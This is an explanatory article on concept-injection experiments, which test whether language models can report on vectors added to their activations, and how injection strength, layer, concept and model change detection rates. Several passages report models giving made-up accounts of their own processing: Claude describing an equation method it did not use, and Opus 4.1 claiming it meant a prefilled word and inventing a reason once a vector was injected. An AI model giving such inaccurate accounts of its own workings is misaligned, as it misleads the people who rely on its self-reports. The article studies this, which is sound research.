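# How layer, strength, concept and model affect whether language models detect injected concepts

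## How does a concept-injection experiment work?

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. A researcher asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, while it answers, adds a pattern representing a known concept, such as bread or the ocean, to its internal activity. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected the injection and named the concept in about one trial in five.

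Researchers usually say that a model "notices" or "detects" an injected concept. Both words refer to the model's answers and what causes them. Lindsey leaves aside whether any experience lies behind those answers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that the model converts the tokens to numbers and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons, the last of which produces one new token. One complete pass through the layers is called a forward pass, and the model repeats it many times to produce a sentence.

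At every token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the stream at layer 30 is the sum of the starting numbers and everything the earlier layers added. The values at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. Layers also use a component called attention to fetch information from earlier positions, so something in the middle of a prompt can affect a word the model writes much later.

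Many concepts correspond to directions in this space of numbers. Adding a vector (a list of numbers as long as the stream) that points in the "ocean" direction makes the model more likely to write about oceans. Researchers call this activation steering and have used it for years to change how models behave. Concept injection uses the same operation, but researchers also ask the model about its own state.

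### The problem of made-up reports

A language model can answer questions about its own thinking in a way that sounds plausible but is wrong. Scientific American describes a case in which Claude solved an equation, then said it had used a textbook procedure that did not match its inner workings. Models train on text in which many people describe their own minds, so a model can learn to produce similar descriptions without inspecting its own workings.

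A model's report about itself can be accurate without being caused by the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied models that choose products on behalf of fictitious characters, and compared the preferences the models stated with the choices they made. Before any training on the characters' preferences, stated preferences matched choices better than chance in all but the smallest model. They think the likely reason is common sense. A model that assumes people like quiet washing machines will choose a quiet one and also report a preference for quiet, so the report is accurate even though the choosing did not cause it. Atkinson and colleagues therefore use the word introspection only for reports that are both accurate and caused by the process they describe.

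Concept injection addresses both difficulties by setting the model's inner state in advance. The experimenter knows which concept was injected and can check the model's report against it. The prompt is identical with and without the injection, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the injection.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
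- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before or while reporting it, and does not simply translate it into words.

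The last of these is the hardest to test. Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the stimulation favours that word. It could do this without registering a thought about love. Asking whether there is an injected thought at all makes this shortcut harder, because the injected vector represents love, not "yes", and the model needs some further computation to get from one to the other. Lindsey counts this only as indirect evidence.

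Some researchers doubt that detecting an injected concept is enough to show introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity and report it. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that noticing an anomaly is introspective access, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation. Much of this dispute is about what should count as introspection, and resolving it would not change the measured detection rates.

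### Making the concept vector

To get a vector for a word, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and records the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply begins. By then the model has read the whole request and is about to speak on the subject. He records the same thing for 100 baseline words, a mixed list that includes desks, gondolas, justice and oxygen, and takes the average. The concept vector is the difference:

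v = a(word) − mean of a(baseline words)

Here a(·) is the activation at that layer and position. The subtraction is needed because most of this activation has little to do with the word. It reflects that the text is English, that it is a request, and that a reply comes next. All the prompts share these features, so the subtraction largely cancels them and leaves roughly what distinguishes this word from other words.

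Lindsey made 50 of these vectors for his main experiment, each for a word such as dust, trumpets, sadness or algorithms. When he added them strongly enough, they pulled the model's output towards the corresponding word, which is some evidence that they represent the intended concepts. He acknowledges that a vector may also carry unintended meanings for the model.

### The prompt and the injection

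The trial is a short conversation. The user first introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and says they can access the model's internals and inject "thoughts" into its mind. They explain that they want to see how well the model detects these thoughts, and that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word while the other half are controls. The model's reply is prewritten as "Ok." The user then asks, under the label "Trial 1", whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

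The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues at every token position to the end of the model's answer. The model therefore reads the explanation undisturbed and the question under the influence of the vector. At each of these positions, at one chosen layer, the experimenter makes the replacement

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream, v the concept vector and α the injection strength. Every later layer then works on the altered stream. Lindsey injects each vector at the same layer from which he took it. On a control trial he adds nothing.

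Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, apply the same rule to two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Macar and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, working mostly on Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer open model from Google. Values of α are not directly comparable across studies. Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by α without first changing its length. Zou and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1, then multiply it by α and by the length of the residual stream at that position, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the residual stream.

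### How an answer counts as a success

Lindsey has a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. An answer succeeds if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is coherent. Garbled text, invented context and failure to address the question all disqualify it, and so does a flat denial that the model has thoughts or can introspect.
- It affirms that there is an injected thought.
- It names the injected concept or something closely related.
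- The affirmation comes before the name or along with it. An answer whose first word is the concept fails automatically.

Requiring the model to report an injected thought before it names the concept enforces the internality criterion. A steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway, and once it has written "ocean" in a conversation that has nothing to do with oceans, it could infer from the stray word that something is off. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) makes a comparison with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which the company injected a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge and the model brought up the bridge incessantly. That model gave no sign of being aware of its fixation until it had seen its own repeated mentions of the bridge. In one of Lindsey's trials with the word "amphitheaters", the model denied any injected thought,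 began to describe its mental state as normal, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. The rules count this as a failure. If "yes" comes first, the model has not yet written anything that could reveal the injection, so the injection must have influenced the answer through the model's activations.

Correctly answering "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected is stronger evidence of detection than correctly naming the concept. The injection is still running while the model writes its answer, so, as Macar and colleagues point out, it is unsurprising that adding a "bread" direction to a late layer can make the model write "bread". The bread vector has no such direct connection to the idea of having undergone an injection. It might still push the model towards "yes" without the model detecting the injection, and researchers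 have run separate control experiments to test this.

Lindsey's instructions tell the judge to accept a sample answer in which the model only describes feeling drawn to the idea of the word, without explicitly saying yes. A steered model might write that without having detected anything, so the judge could count false detections. The judges also differ between studies. Macar and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini, and Lederman and Mahowald use Claude 3 Haiku. Zou and colleagues consider such judges potentially unreliable and don't use one. They inject at one of ten labelled positions in the prompt and have the model give the label or answer "none", so that a program can mark the reply right or wrong.

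### What the rates measure

Four measures recur in this research, and Macar and colleagues define them most explicitly.

| Measure | Out of | Trials in which the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | injection trials | reports an injected thought |
| False positive rate | control trials | reports an injected thought |
| Introspection rate | injection trials | reports an injected thought and names the concept |
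| Forced identification rate | injection trials with a prewritten "yes" | names the concept |

For forced identification, the researchers begin the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", and the model continues from there. This measures its ability to name the concept separately from its tendency to report an injection.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. According to the prompt, injections occur on half the trials, so a model might guess "yes" half the time. It would then reach a detection rate of 50% without detecting anything, but its false positive rate would also be 50%. Macar and colleagues credit a model with introspective awareness only when its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate.

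The studies also divide by different totals when calculating the detection rate. Lindsey, like Macar and colleagues, counts an incoherent answer as a failure, whereas Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent answers. Suppose a strong injection garbles 60 answers out of 100, and 20 of the remaining 40 report a thought. The detection rate is 20% by the first method and 50% by the second.

Four invented answers to an injection of "ocean" show how the scoring works.

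| Answer | Counts as detection | Counts as introspection |
|---|---|---|
| "No. This seems like an ordinary question to me." | no | no |
| "No, nothing unusual. All is quiet, with only the tide coming in and gulls over the water." | no | no |
| "Yes, I think there is one. It seems to be about an apple." | yes | no |
| "Yes, there is something here that our conversation doesn't explain. I think it is the ocean." | yes | yes |

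If these were the only four trials, the detection rate would be 50% and the introspection rate 25%.

The second answer resembles a real one. With the ocean vector injected, one model denied detecting a thought and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector plainly affected the output, but the model did not report it. Lindsey treats such cases as failures but allows that some detection may have taken place inside the model, hidden by another tendency such as a trained habit of refusal. The third answer is also realistic, since "apple" is the most common wrong guess in both of the models that Lederman and Mahowald tested. They sort affirmative answers into correct, wrong and vague, where a vague answer reports a thought without saying what it is about. Wrong and vague answers raise the detection rate but not the introspection rate.

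### The headline result

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 met all the conditions in about 20% of injection trials. This introspection rate does not count a trial as a success if the model said yes but named the wrong word. None of the production models, the versions Anthropic had released to the public, gave a false positive across 100 control trials.

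With only 10 successes in 50 trials, the 20% success rate has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, and picking the best of many combinations afterwards probably inflates it a little. Zero false positives in 100 control trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for these results, because the model never reported a thought on control trials and reported the right one, out of a whole vocabulary, in a fifth of injection trials.

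The experiment can check only whether the model says "yes" and names the right concept. Models often add that the thought felt intense or out of place, but Lindsey has no way to check these details, and the wording of the prompt may well have suggested them. He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the model had not been trained on the task and had to do all its introspection in a single forward pass.

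Most trials failed even at the best setting, and more failed at other settings. Researchers have since varied the strength of the injection, the layer that receives it, the concept, and the model, including the post-training that turned it into an assistant, to see how each affects the success rate.

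## How strong must an injection be?

For a model to report an injection, the injection must be strong enough to affect its answer about injected thoughts but weak enough that it can still answer. In Claude Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The best values differ for other models, but much of the difference comes from how researchers measure strength and score nonsensical answers.

### From denial to breakdown

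Lindsey tested strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually answered that it detected no injected thought. The simplest explanation is that the vector was too weak for the model to detect.

Strengths 2 and 4 produced the most successes, in roughly equal numbers. With the "dust" vector at strength 2, the model reported that dust felt artificially prominent in its processing and concluded that the thought was injected. With the "poetry" vector at the same strength, it described something arriving from outside its usual process and guessed that the thought was about language or poetry.

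At high strengths the concept took over the answer, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". It took several forms:

- The model described things it could not perceive. The "dust" vector produced "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if the model were looking at a surface.
- It lost track of what it was. The "vegetables" vector produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which makes sense from a person who eats.
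- It ignored the question. The "poetry" vector produced an answer beginning "I find poetry as a living breath".

Stronger injections still often produced garbled text.

All three answers mention the injected concept, so a judge who looked only for the word would count them as successes. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model mentioned the concept more often as the strength rose. The concept's influence on the text therefore keeps growing with strength, while the model's ability to report an injection rises and then falls.

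At high strengths, the model's answers to the unrelated questions also became incoherent, neither yes nor no, so the breakdown has little to do with introspection. At strength 2 those answers stayed coherent, so Opus 4.1 can report injections at a strength that doesn't disrupt its ability to answer ordinary questions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments points to a similar middle range of strengths. He injected a concept at strengths up to 16 while the model read an unrelated sentence. In separate trials, he asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Opus 4.1 could do both at intermediate strengths, within a limited range of layers.

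### Why one threshold does not fit the data

Lindsey found that the best injection strength varied from concept to concept, and that Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. He regards these misses as more genuine failures of introspection than the model's denials at low strength, because the injection was not weak by the standard of other concepts.

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 and strength 4, with 100 trials for each. The detection rate averaged 38.2% but varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. If a single threshold strength determined detection, nearly all the concepts would have fallen into one of these two groups. The other 382 had rates in between, so at a given strength, the model detects most concepts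 on some trials and not on others.

One possible explanation is that some concept vectors are longer than others. Macar and colleagues do not rescale their vectors to a common length, so multiplying a long vector by 4 changes the residual stream more than multiplying a short one by 4. The vectors had an average length of 4,664, with a standard deviation of 982. At α = 4, the injected vector has a length of about 14,700 if the original is one standard deviation below average, and about 22,600, or roughly 50% more, if it is one standard deviation above.

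Yet longer vectors were not easier to detect. The rank correlation between length and detection rate was weakly negative (−0.15). It rose to +0.16 when the researchers controlled for how far each vector points along the line from the average poorly detected concept to the average well detected one. Length may help a little, but the direction of the vector matters far more. Lindsey's results are consistent with this. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when they were at least as long as a concept vector at strength 8.

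A detection rate measured at one strength may include failures caused by the choice of strength. If a model detects 38% of injections at α = 4, some of the missed concepts may have needed α = 6, and others may already have been disrupting the answer. Choosing the best strength for each concept would raise the rate, but it would also give the experimenter more chances to pick out lucky results.

### Strength in the open models

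In Gemma3-27B, raising the injection strength at layer 37 from α = 2 to α = 4 increased the detection rate from 10.8% to 38.2%. The introspection rate was highest at α = 4.

The model was also better at naming the concept when the injection was stronger. At α = 2, it reported a thought and named the concept in 4.6% of trials, or about 43% of the trials in which it reported a thought. At α = 4, the share of reported thoughts for which it named the concept ranged from 47% for concepts it seldom detected to 66% for those it detected at least 90% of the time.

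Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B at five strengths from 3.5 to 6 and Llama 3.1 405B at nine strengths from 3 to 11. Llama's detection rate stayed below 25% at strengths 3 to 6, even at the best layer, and its answers lost almost all coherence at 11. Lederman and Mahowald therefore based their main analysis of Llama on strengths 7 to 10.

| Model | Strengths tested | Most useful strengths | What happened outside them |
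|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 and 4 | Denials at low strength; answers taken over by the concept at high strength |
| Gemma3-27B | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | 10.8% detection at 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | Whole range analysed | Coherence fell towards 6, most of all in late layers |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 to 11 | 7 to 10 | Under 25% detection at 3 to 6; near-total loss of coherence at 11 |

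Coherence fell in both of Lederman and Mahowald's models as the strength rose, but how much it fell depended heavily on the layer. Qwen stayed highly coherent at low and moderate strengths when the injection came in its early and middle layers, and broke down when it came at layer 80 or later. At layer 35 and strength 6, about 71% of answers were coherent (2,915 from five rounds of 821 concepts). The same strength can therefore make nearly every answer incoherent at one layer and leave most answers coherent at another.

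Post-training can also change the limit. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that drives refusals from Gemma3-27B's activations. The modified model lost coherence at higher strengths, so they compared it with the original at α = 2. The 10.8% figure comes from that comparison and understates what the original model can do.

The reported detection rates also depend on which strengths are included. Lindsey's figure of about 20% comes from the best strength and layer he found. Lederman and Mahowald average over the strengths they kept. For Llama, they kept only those at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer and at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer. Of the nine strengths, this excluded the four at which Llama detected little.

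### What α measures

In the table, Llama needs an α of 7 or more where Gemma needs 4, but this does not show that Llama is less sensitive. Each study multiplies a vector by α, and these vectors have different lengths and are added to residual streams of different sizes.

Researchers express injection strength in three ways. In the formulas below, v is the concept vector, h is the residual stream at one position, and ‖ ‖ means length.

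- **Raw vector:** h ← h + αv. The injection adds a length of α‖v‖. Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Lederman and Mahowald all do this.
- **Unit vector:** h ← h + αv/‖v‖. The experimenter first shrinks or stretches the vector to length 1, so the injection adds a length of exactly α. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, use this convention with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.
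- **Relative to the stream:** h ← h + α‖h‖v/‖v‖. The injection adds α times the length of the stream at that position. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*.

We can convert a strength from one convention to another by working out the length that the injection adds. For an average concept in Gemma, α = 4 on the raw scale adds a length of 4 × 4,664 = 18,656, so the same injection would have α = 18,656 on the unit scale. For the relative scale, we also need the length of the residual stream. If it were 50,000 (an invented figure), α would be 18,656 / 50,000, or about 0.37.

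| Convention | Length added | α for the same injection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | α‖v‖ | 4 |
| Unit vector | α | 18,656 |
| Relative to the stream | α‖h‖ | 0.37, if ‖h‖ = 50,000 |

Comparing coefficients directly can be misleading. Hahami and colleagues had their best results at a coefficient of 9, which looks stronger than Gemma's 4. In Gemma, an added length of 9 would correspond to a raw α of 9 / 4,664, or about 0.002, which is a thousandth of the strength at which Gemma detected one injection in ten. The same length can be a substantial disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B because its activations are on a different scale.

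Injection strengths are not directly comparable even between two studies that both use raw vectors, because each model has its own typical vector length. The raw scale does have a reference point, though, because each concept vector is a difference between activations. An injection of "bread" at α = 1 is as large as the difference that a real request about bread makes at the position where the researchers recorded it. The successful injections in Opus 4.1 and Gemma were mostly two to four times that size, and they continued at every token of the answer.

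The relative scale is easier to compare across models because it expresses the injection's size as a fraction of the existing activation's size. But it doesn't account for direction, so two injections of the same relative size can have very different effects, as the results for the 500 concepts tested on Gemma suggest.

### How scoring changes the usable range

Beyond a certain strength, many answers are incoherent, so how researchers score them starts to affect the detection rate. Lindsey counts them as failures, as do Macar and colleagues, while Lederman and Mahowald exclude answers that are garbled, off topic or full of invented circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald still include coherent answers in which the model denies having thoughts at all, and these lower their detection rate.

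The "speck of dust" answer, for example, is a failed trial under Lindsey's rules and lowers the detection rate. Under Lederman and Mahowald's rules, a judge would probably class it as a hallucination, which would exclude it from the calculation.

When several strengths are tested, the choice of method can change which one looks best. The following example uses invented numbers, with 100 injection trials at each strength.

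| Strength | Coherent answers | Coherent answers that report a thought | Rate if incoherent answers count as failures | Rate if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 90 | 36 | 36% | 40% |
| High | 40 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Very high | 10 | 6 | 6% | 60% |

For the same model answers, the first method shows detection peaking at medium strength and then falling, while the second shows it rising up to the highest strength in the table, which makes the usable range seem much wider.

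Counting incoherent answers as failures measures how often an injection of a given strength leads to a usable report. Excluding them measures how often the model reports an injection when it can still answer, which is closer to what a study of the detection mechanism needs. But this second rate becomes less reliable as coherence falls. With 821 concepts and a minimum coherence of 5%, it could be based on as few as 41 answers. Those answers may also be unrepresentative, because the concepts that still yield coherent answers under strong injection are probably the ones whose vectors disrupt the model least.

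A detection rate at high strength is hard to interpret without the share of coherent answers. Lederman and Mahowald publish both by layer and strength. But in the results from Lindsey and from Macar and colleagues, a low rate at high strength could mean either that the model clearly answered no or that it could not answer.

### Can a model tell how strong an injection was?

Hahami and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could grade the strength of an injection, which would show that its internal signal carries more information than a plain yes or no. Using ten concepts, they described four categories to the model and asked it to choose one without telling it the coefficient: weak (a coefficient from 1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 and above). A random choice would be right 25% of the time.

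Hahami and colleagues tested only three injection coefficients (4, 9 and 16), and at the best setting the model chose the right strength category in 70% of trials. In those trials, the injection was at layer 18 and the coefficient was always 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that answered "moderate" every time, regardless of the injection, would have scored 100%. The design therefore does not support their conclusion that the model can reliably classify injection strength.

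If the model was grading strength, its answers should change with the coefficient when the layer is held fixed. The overall result gives little sign of this. Across all settings, the model was right in 18.3% of trials, which is below chance. Always answering "moderate" would have been right about a third of the time, assuming equal numbers of trials at each coefficient. Incoherent answers count as errors and may explain part of the shortfall, so the model may still have had some information about strength. But given the low overall accuracy, the 70% figure is not evidence that it did.

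In a later revision of the paper, Hahami and colleagues used a better test. They gave the model two sentences, told it that one contained a stronger injected thought, and asked which. They injected only at the tokens of the two sentences, so they were not altering the model's activations while it answered. They began its reply with "The sentence with the stronger injected thought is SENTENCE" and checked whether "1" or "2" got the higher score as the next token. Chance accuracy is 50%, and a model that always favours the same number does no better if the stronger injection appears equally often in each position.

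In this comparison the model performed far above chance when the injection was in layers 0 to 5 of 32, but failed when it was in layer 15 or later. The first version of the paper reported the opposite pattern, with accuracy rising towards later layers and peaking at layer 18. This reversal is another reason to disregard the 70% figure.

The fixed coefficients may partly explain the advantage of early layers. The norm of the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a unit vector multiplied by 6 disturbs the stream proportionally more near the start of the model than near the end. Scaling each injection to the stream's norm at that layer would separate the effect of the layer from the effect of relative strength.

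The comparison is good evidence that information about relative strength can affect the model's answer. It is weaker evidence that the model notices the difference unprompted, because the model learns from the question that one injection is stronger, and the prewritten reply commits it to choosing a sentence.

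## At which layers are injections noticed?

Injections into Claude Opus 4.1 worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In open models, the best layer ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through. It also depends on whether the model has to only report an injection or also name the concept.

### The peak in Opus 4.1

Lindsey injected 50 concepts at roughly evenly spaced layers throughout each model. In Opus 4.1 at strength 2, the introspection rate peaked sharply at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In the other Claude models, the rate usually peaked in the second half, and some of the peaks were broader.

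The sweep locates the peak only approximately. With 50 trials per layer, a neighbouring layer that is equally good could easily show half as many successes by chance. The best layer could also lie between two that he tested.

When the concept was injected at layers after the peak, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after writing the word. The "amphitheaters" answer came from an injection at one of these later layers. The model first denied having an injected thought, then reported one after writing the word.

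A likely reason is that a vector added late passes through few layers before the model outputs a token. Those layers are enough to make "amphitheaters" a more probable next word, but may be too few to detect the injection. Once the model has written "amphitheaters", the word enters again at the first layer as ordinary text, so every layer can help detect that it doesn't fit the conversation.

### The vector changes with the layer

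Lindsey took each vector from the same layer at which he injected it, so whenever he moved the injection, he also changed the vector. The "bread" vector from one third of the way through the model is a different list of numbers from the one at two thirds. As he acknowledges, the peak therefore reflects both where the model represents concepts and how it processes them afterwards. Opus 4.1 may represent bread most clearly at the two-thirds layer, which would make the vector from there better, or the layers after that point may be the best able to respond to an injection, whatever the quality of the vector.

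An experiment could separate these explanations by taking vectors from every layer and injecting each one at every layer. This would give a grid of results, of which Lindsey's sweep covers only the diagonal. Suppose the introspection rate is 20% when the vector is taken from the two-thirds layer and injected there, and 3% (an invented figure) when it is taken from the one-third layer and injected there. If the rate stays near 20% when the two-thirds vector is injected at the one-third layer, the quality of the vector explains the peak. If it drops to about 3%, the layer of injection explains the peak.

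Vectors from different layers can differ in length, so the experimenter running this test should scale each one to the same fraction of the residual stream's length. Otherwise every swap would also change the relative strength of the injection. The experimenter should also check that a transplanted bread vector still makes the model write about bread, because a model may not represent bread in the same way at every layer. If the vector no longer has this effect, a low introspection rate is not evidence about where the model can detect injections.

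Random vectors would avoid the second problem, as they don't come from any layer and have no meaning to lose. Injecting them at different layers would show how the injection layer alone affects detection. This would need many trials, though, because even at the best layer and a high strength, Opus 4.1 reported a random vector in only 9 of 100 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some evidence about where models represent concepts without injection. He told models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other trials told them not to think about the word. At each layer, he measured how closely the models' activations pointed in the direction of the word's concept vector. The activations matched the vector more closely when models were told to think about the word. This gap typically appeared in the latter half of the model and shrank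 towards the very end. In Opus 4.1, the match had fallen back to its baseline by the final layer.

The model's own representations of a word thus appear at roughly the depths where injections work best. This fits the explanation that concept vectors from these layers are better, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, because the layers that follow may also be the right ones for detecting an injection.

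### Telling an injected word from the text

Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 on two other tasks that involve injected concepts and compared which layers worked best for each. In one, described earlier, the model either names the injected word or copies out the sentence it is reading.

Concept vectors come from prompts that contain the word, so injecting "bread" might make the model behave as if it had read "bread" in the text. The task tests for this, since a model that did so should confuse the injected word with the sentence.

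Lindsey tested 50 pairings of a sentence and an injected word. A pairing counted as a success only if the model copied the sentence exactly and identified the injected word. To score the word, a judge picked the closest match to the model's answer from a list of ten that included the injected word, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the Claude models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was the same as in the main experiment.

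This is a less demanding test of introspection than the main experiment, because the question presupposes that the model is thinking about a word. The model has to name the word but doesn't have to notice that it is there. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, since earlier research had shown that middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the words a model reads or writes. He also found informally that the Opus models did much worse without "Answer immediately" in the prompt. He therefore treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

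### Accepting a word as intended

The other task uses prefilling, which means writing part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

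Lindsey then injected the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer, so that the model would seem to have had the word in mind already. Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Lindsey measured how often the model called the answer unintentional across 50 pairings of a sentence and a word.

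He ran two controls. In the first, he injected the vector of a different word to check whether any disturbance would make the model accept "bread". The "bread" vector had an effect beyond that of other words' vectors. In the second, he injected the "bread" vector after the prefilled answer, at the tokens of the question about intention, and found no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends on its activations before the word appeared, and a general inclination towards bread when it answers doesn't explain why it accepts the word.

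This task worked best at a layer slightly past halfway through Opus 4.1. The layer two-thirds of the way through, which was best for the other two tasks, was not effective here.

### Evidence against a single mechanism

Opus 4.1 can report an injected thought when the injection is made two-thirds of the way through the model, but an injection at that layer doesn't lead it to claim that it meant to say a prefilled word. If one mechanism handled every kind of introspection, an injection that worked in one task should work in the others. Lindsey concludes that models have a collection of mechanisms, which they use in different contexts.

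The extraction problem doesn't undermine this comparison, because both tasks used the same kind of vector. The "bread" vector from the two-thirds layer evidently represents bread well enough for the model to name it, so a poor vector is unlikely to explain the failure in the prefilling task. More likely, the model judges its intentions from activations in earlier layers, which an injection at two thirds comes too late to affect. Or the vector from that layer may represent the topic of bread but not the intention to say "bread".

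Lindsey also suggests that the two tasks with the same best layer share a mechanism. The evidence for this is weaker, because if the concept vectors work best two-thirds of the way through the model, both tasks could peak there even if the model solved them in different ways.

### Detection and naming in Gemma

In open models, reporting an injection and naming the concept also work best at different layers, within the main experiment itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at a range of layers in Gemma3-27B. The detection rate was highest for injections in the middle layers, but forced identification, in which the response starts from a prewritten "yes", succeeded more often towards the late layers.

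The introspection rate counts only injections that the model both reports and names correctly, so it can peak at a layer that has neither the most detections nor the best naming. Suppose a model reports 60% of injections at a middle layer but names only 10% of those correctly, for an introspection rate of 6%. At a late layer, it reports 10% and names 80% of those correctly, for a rate of 8%. At a layer in between, it reports 40% and names half of those correctly, for a rate of 20%. In Gemma, the introspection rate was highest at layer 37 of 62, or 60% of the way through the model.

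Macar and colleagues also checked whether the concepts that Gemma detected most often were the ones it could name. This was true only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. They infer that detection and naming rely on mostly separate mechanisms, which may overlap in some layers.

### Qwen and Llama

The separation is wider in Qwen3-235B. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), another version of the study described earlier, tested 15 injection layers in Qwen, labelled L20 to L90, and 8 in Llama 3.1 405B over the same range. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9% at L30, while its introspection rate peaked at only 13.9% at L70. The introspection rate at L30 was therefore at most 13.9%, so Qwen named the right concept in at most about a quarter of the injections it reported there.

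Llama doesn't show this pattern. Its detection rate (31.7%) and its introspection rate (12.9%) both peaked at L30, so it named the concept in about 41% of the injections it reported at that layer. By L50 its introspection rate had fallen to about 4.5%.

Qwen's late peak should be treated with some caution. The share of coherent answers dropped sharply at L65 to L75, so the 13.9% is based on fewer answers and would be lower under Lindsey's scoring. Lederman and Mahowald's judge recorded whether the model reported the thought before or after naming the concept, but a report could count as correct either way. An answer like the one about amphitheaters fails under Lindsey's rules but could pass under theirs, and Lindsey saw such answers especially at late layers. Yes-bias may also account for some of Qwen's late-layer reports.

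Qwen can also detect injections at later layers. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 75 of the same model, about 80% of the way through, and with their standard prompt the model detected them at a moderate rate, with no false positives. That layer is close to the one where Lederman and Mahowald found that the model was best at naming the injected concept.

The labels L30 and L70 most likely refer to layer numbers rather than percentages of network depth. Lederman and Mahowald's summary says the main early-layer effect in their control experiments occurs at 25–35% of depth in both models. In Llama, the effect is strongest around L40. Layer 40 of 126 is at 32% of depth, which fits that range, whereas 40% would not. In Qwen, the effect occurs at L25 to L35, which matches the range exactly if the labels are percentages. However, Qwen has 94 layers, so the two readings differ little.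 The difference matters more for Llama, because a sweep that ends at layer 90 covers only the first 71% of the model and leaves the late layers untested.

### How far does "two thirds" generalise?

The table gives each peak as a fraction of the model's depth, treating the L labels as layer numbers. If the labels are percentages, the figures in brackets apply instead.

| Model | Measure | Peak |
|---|---|---|
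| Claude Opus 4.1 | Introspection rate | about 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Naming the injected word and copying the text | about 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Accepting a prefilled word as intended | slightly over 0.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | Introspection rate | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | Detection rate | 0.32 (0.30) |
| Qwen3-235B | Introspection rate | 0.74 (0.70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection and introspection rates | 0.24 (0.30) |

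Lindsey's figure of two thirds is the depth at which the introspection rate peaks, so it should be compared with the introspection peaks of the other models. Gemma's and Qwen's are fairly close to it, and Llama's is far away. Readers of Lederman and Mahowald's contrast with Claude might instead compare Lindsey's figure with Qwen's detection peak, which makes the models look more different than they are. Lindsey doesn't give a separate layer curve for reports that don't correctly name the concept, so Opus 4.1 might also detect injections best at a layer earlier than its introspection peak.

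In other tasks, the best layer for injection is further from two thirds of the way through the model. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of several sentences had received an injection. It did best when the injection was in layers 0 to 5 of 32, and its performance fell sharply at later layers. The same early layers were best when it compared the strengths of two injections. The fixed length of their vectors probably favours the early layers here too. Even so, identifying which sentence received an injection seems to rely much less on the later layers than naming the injected concept does.

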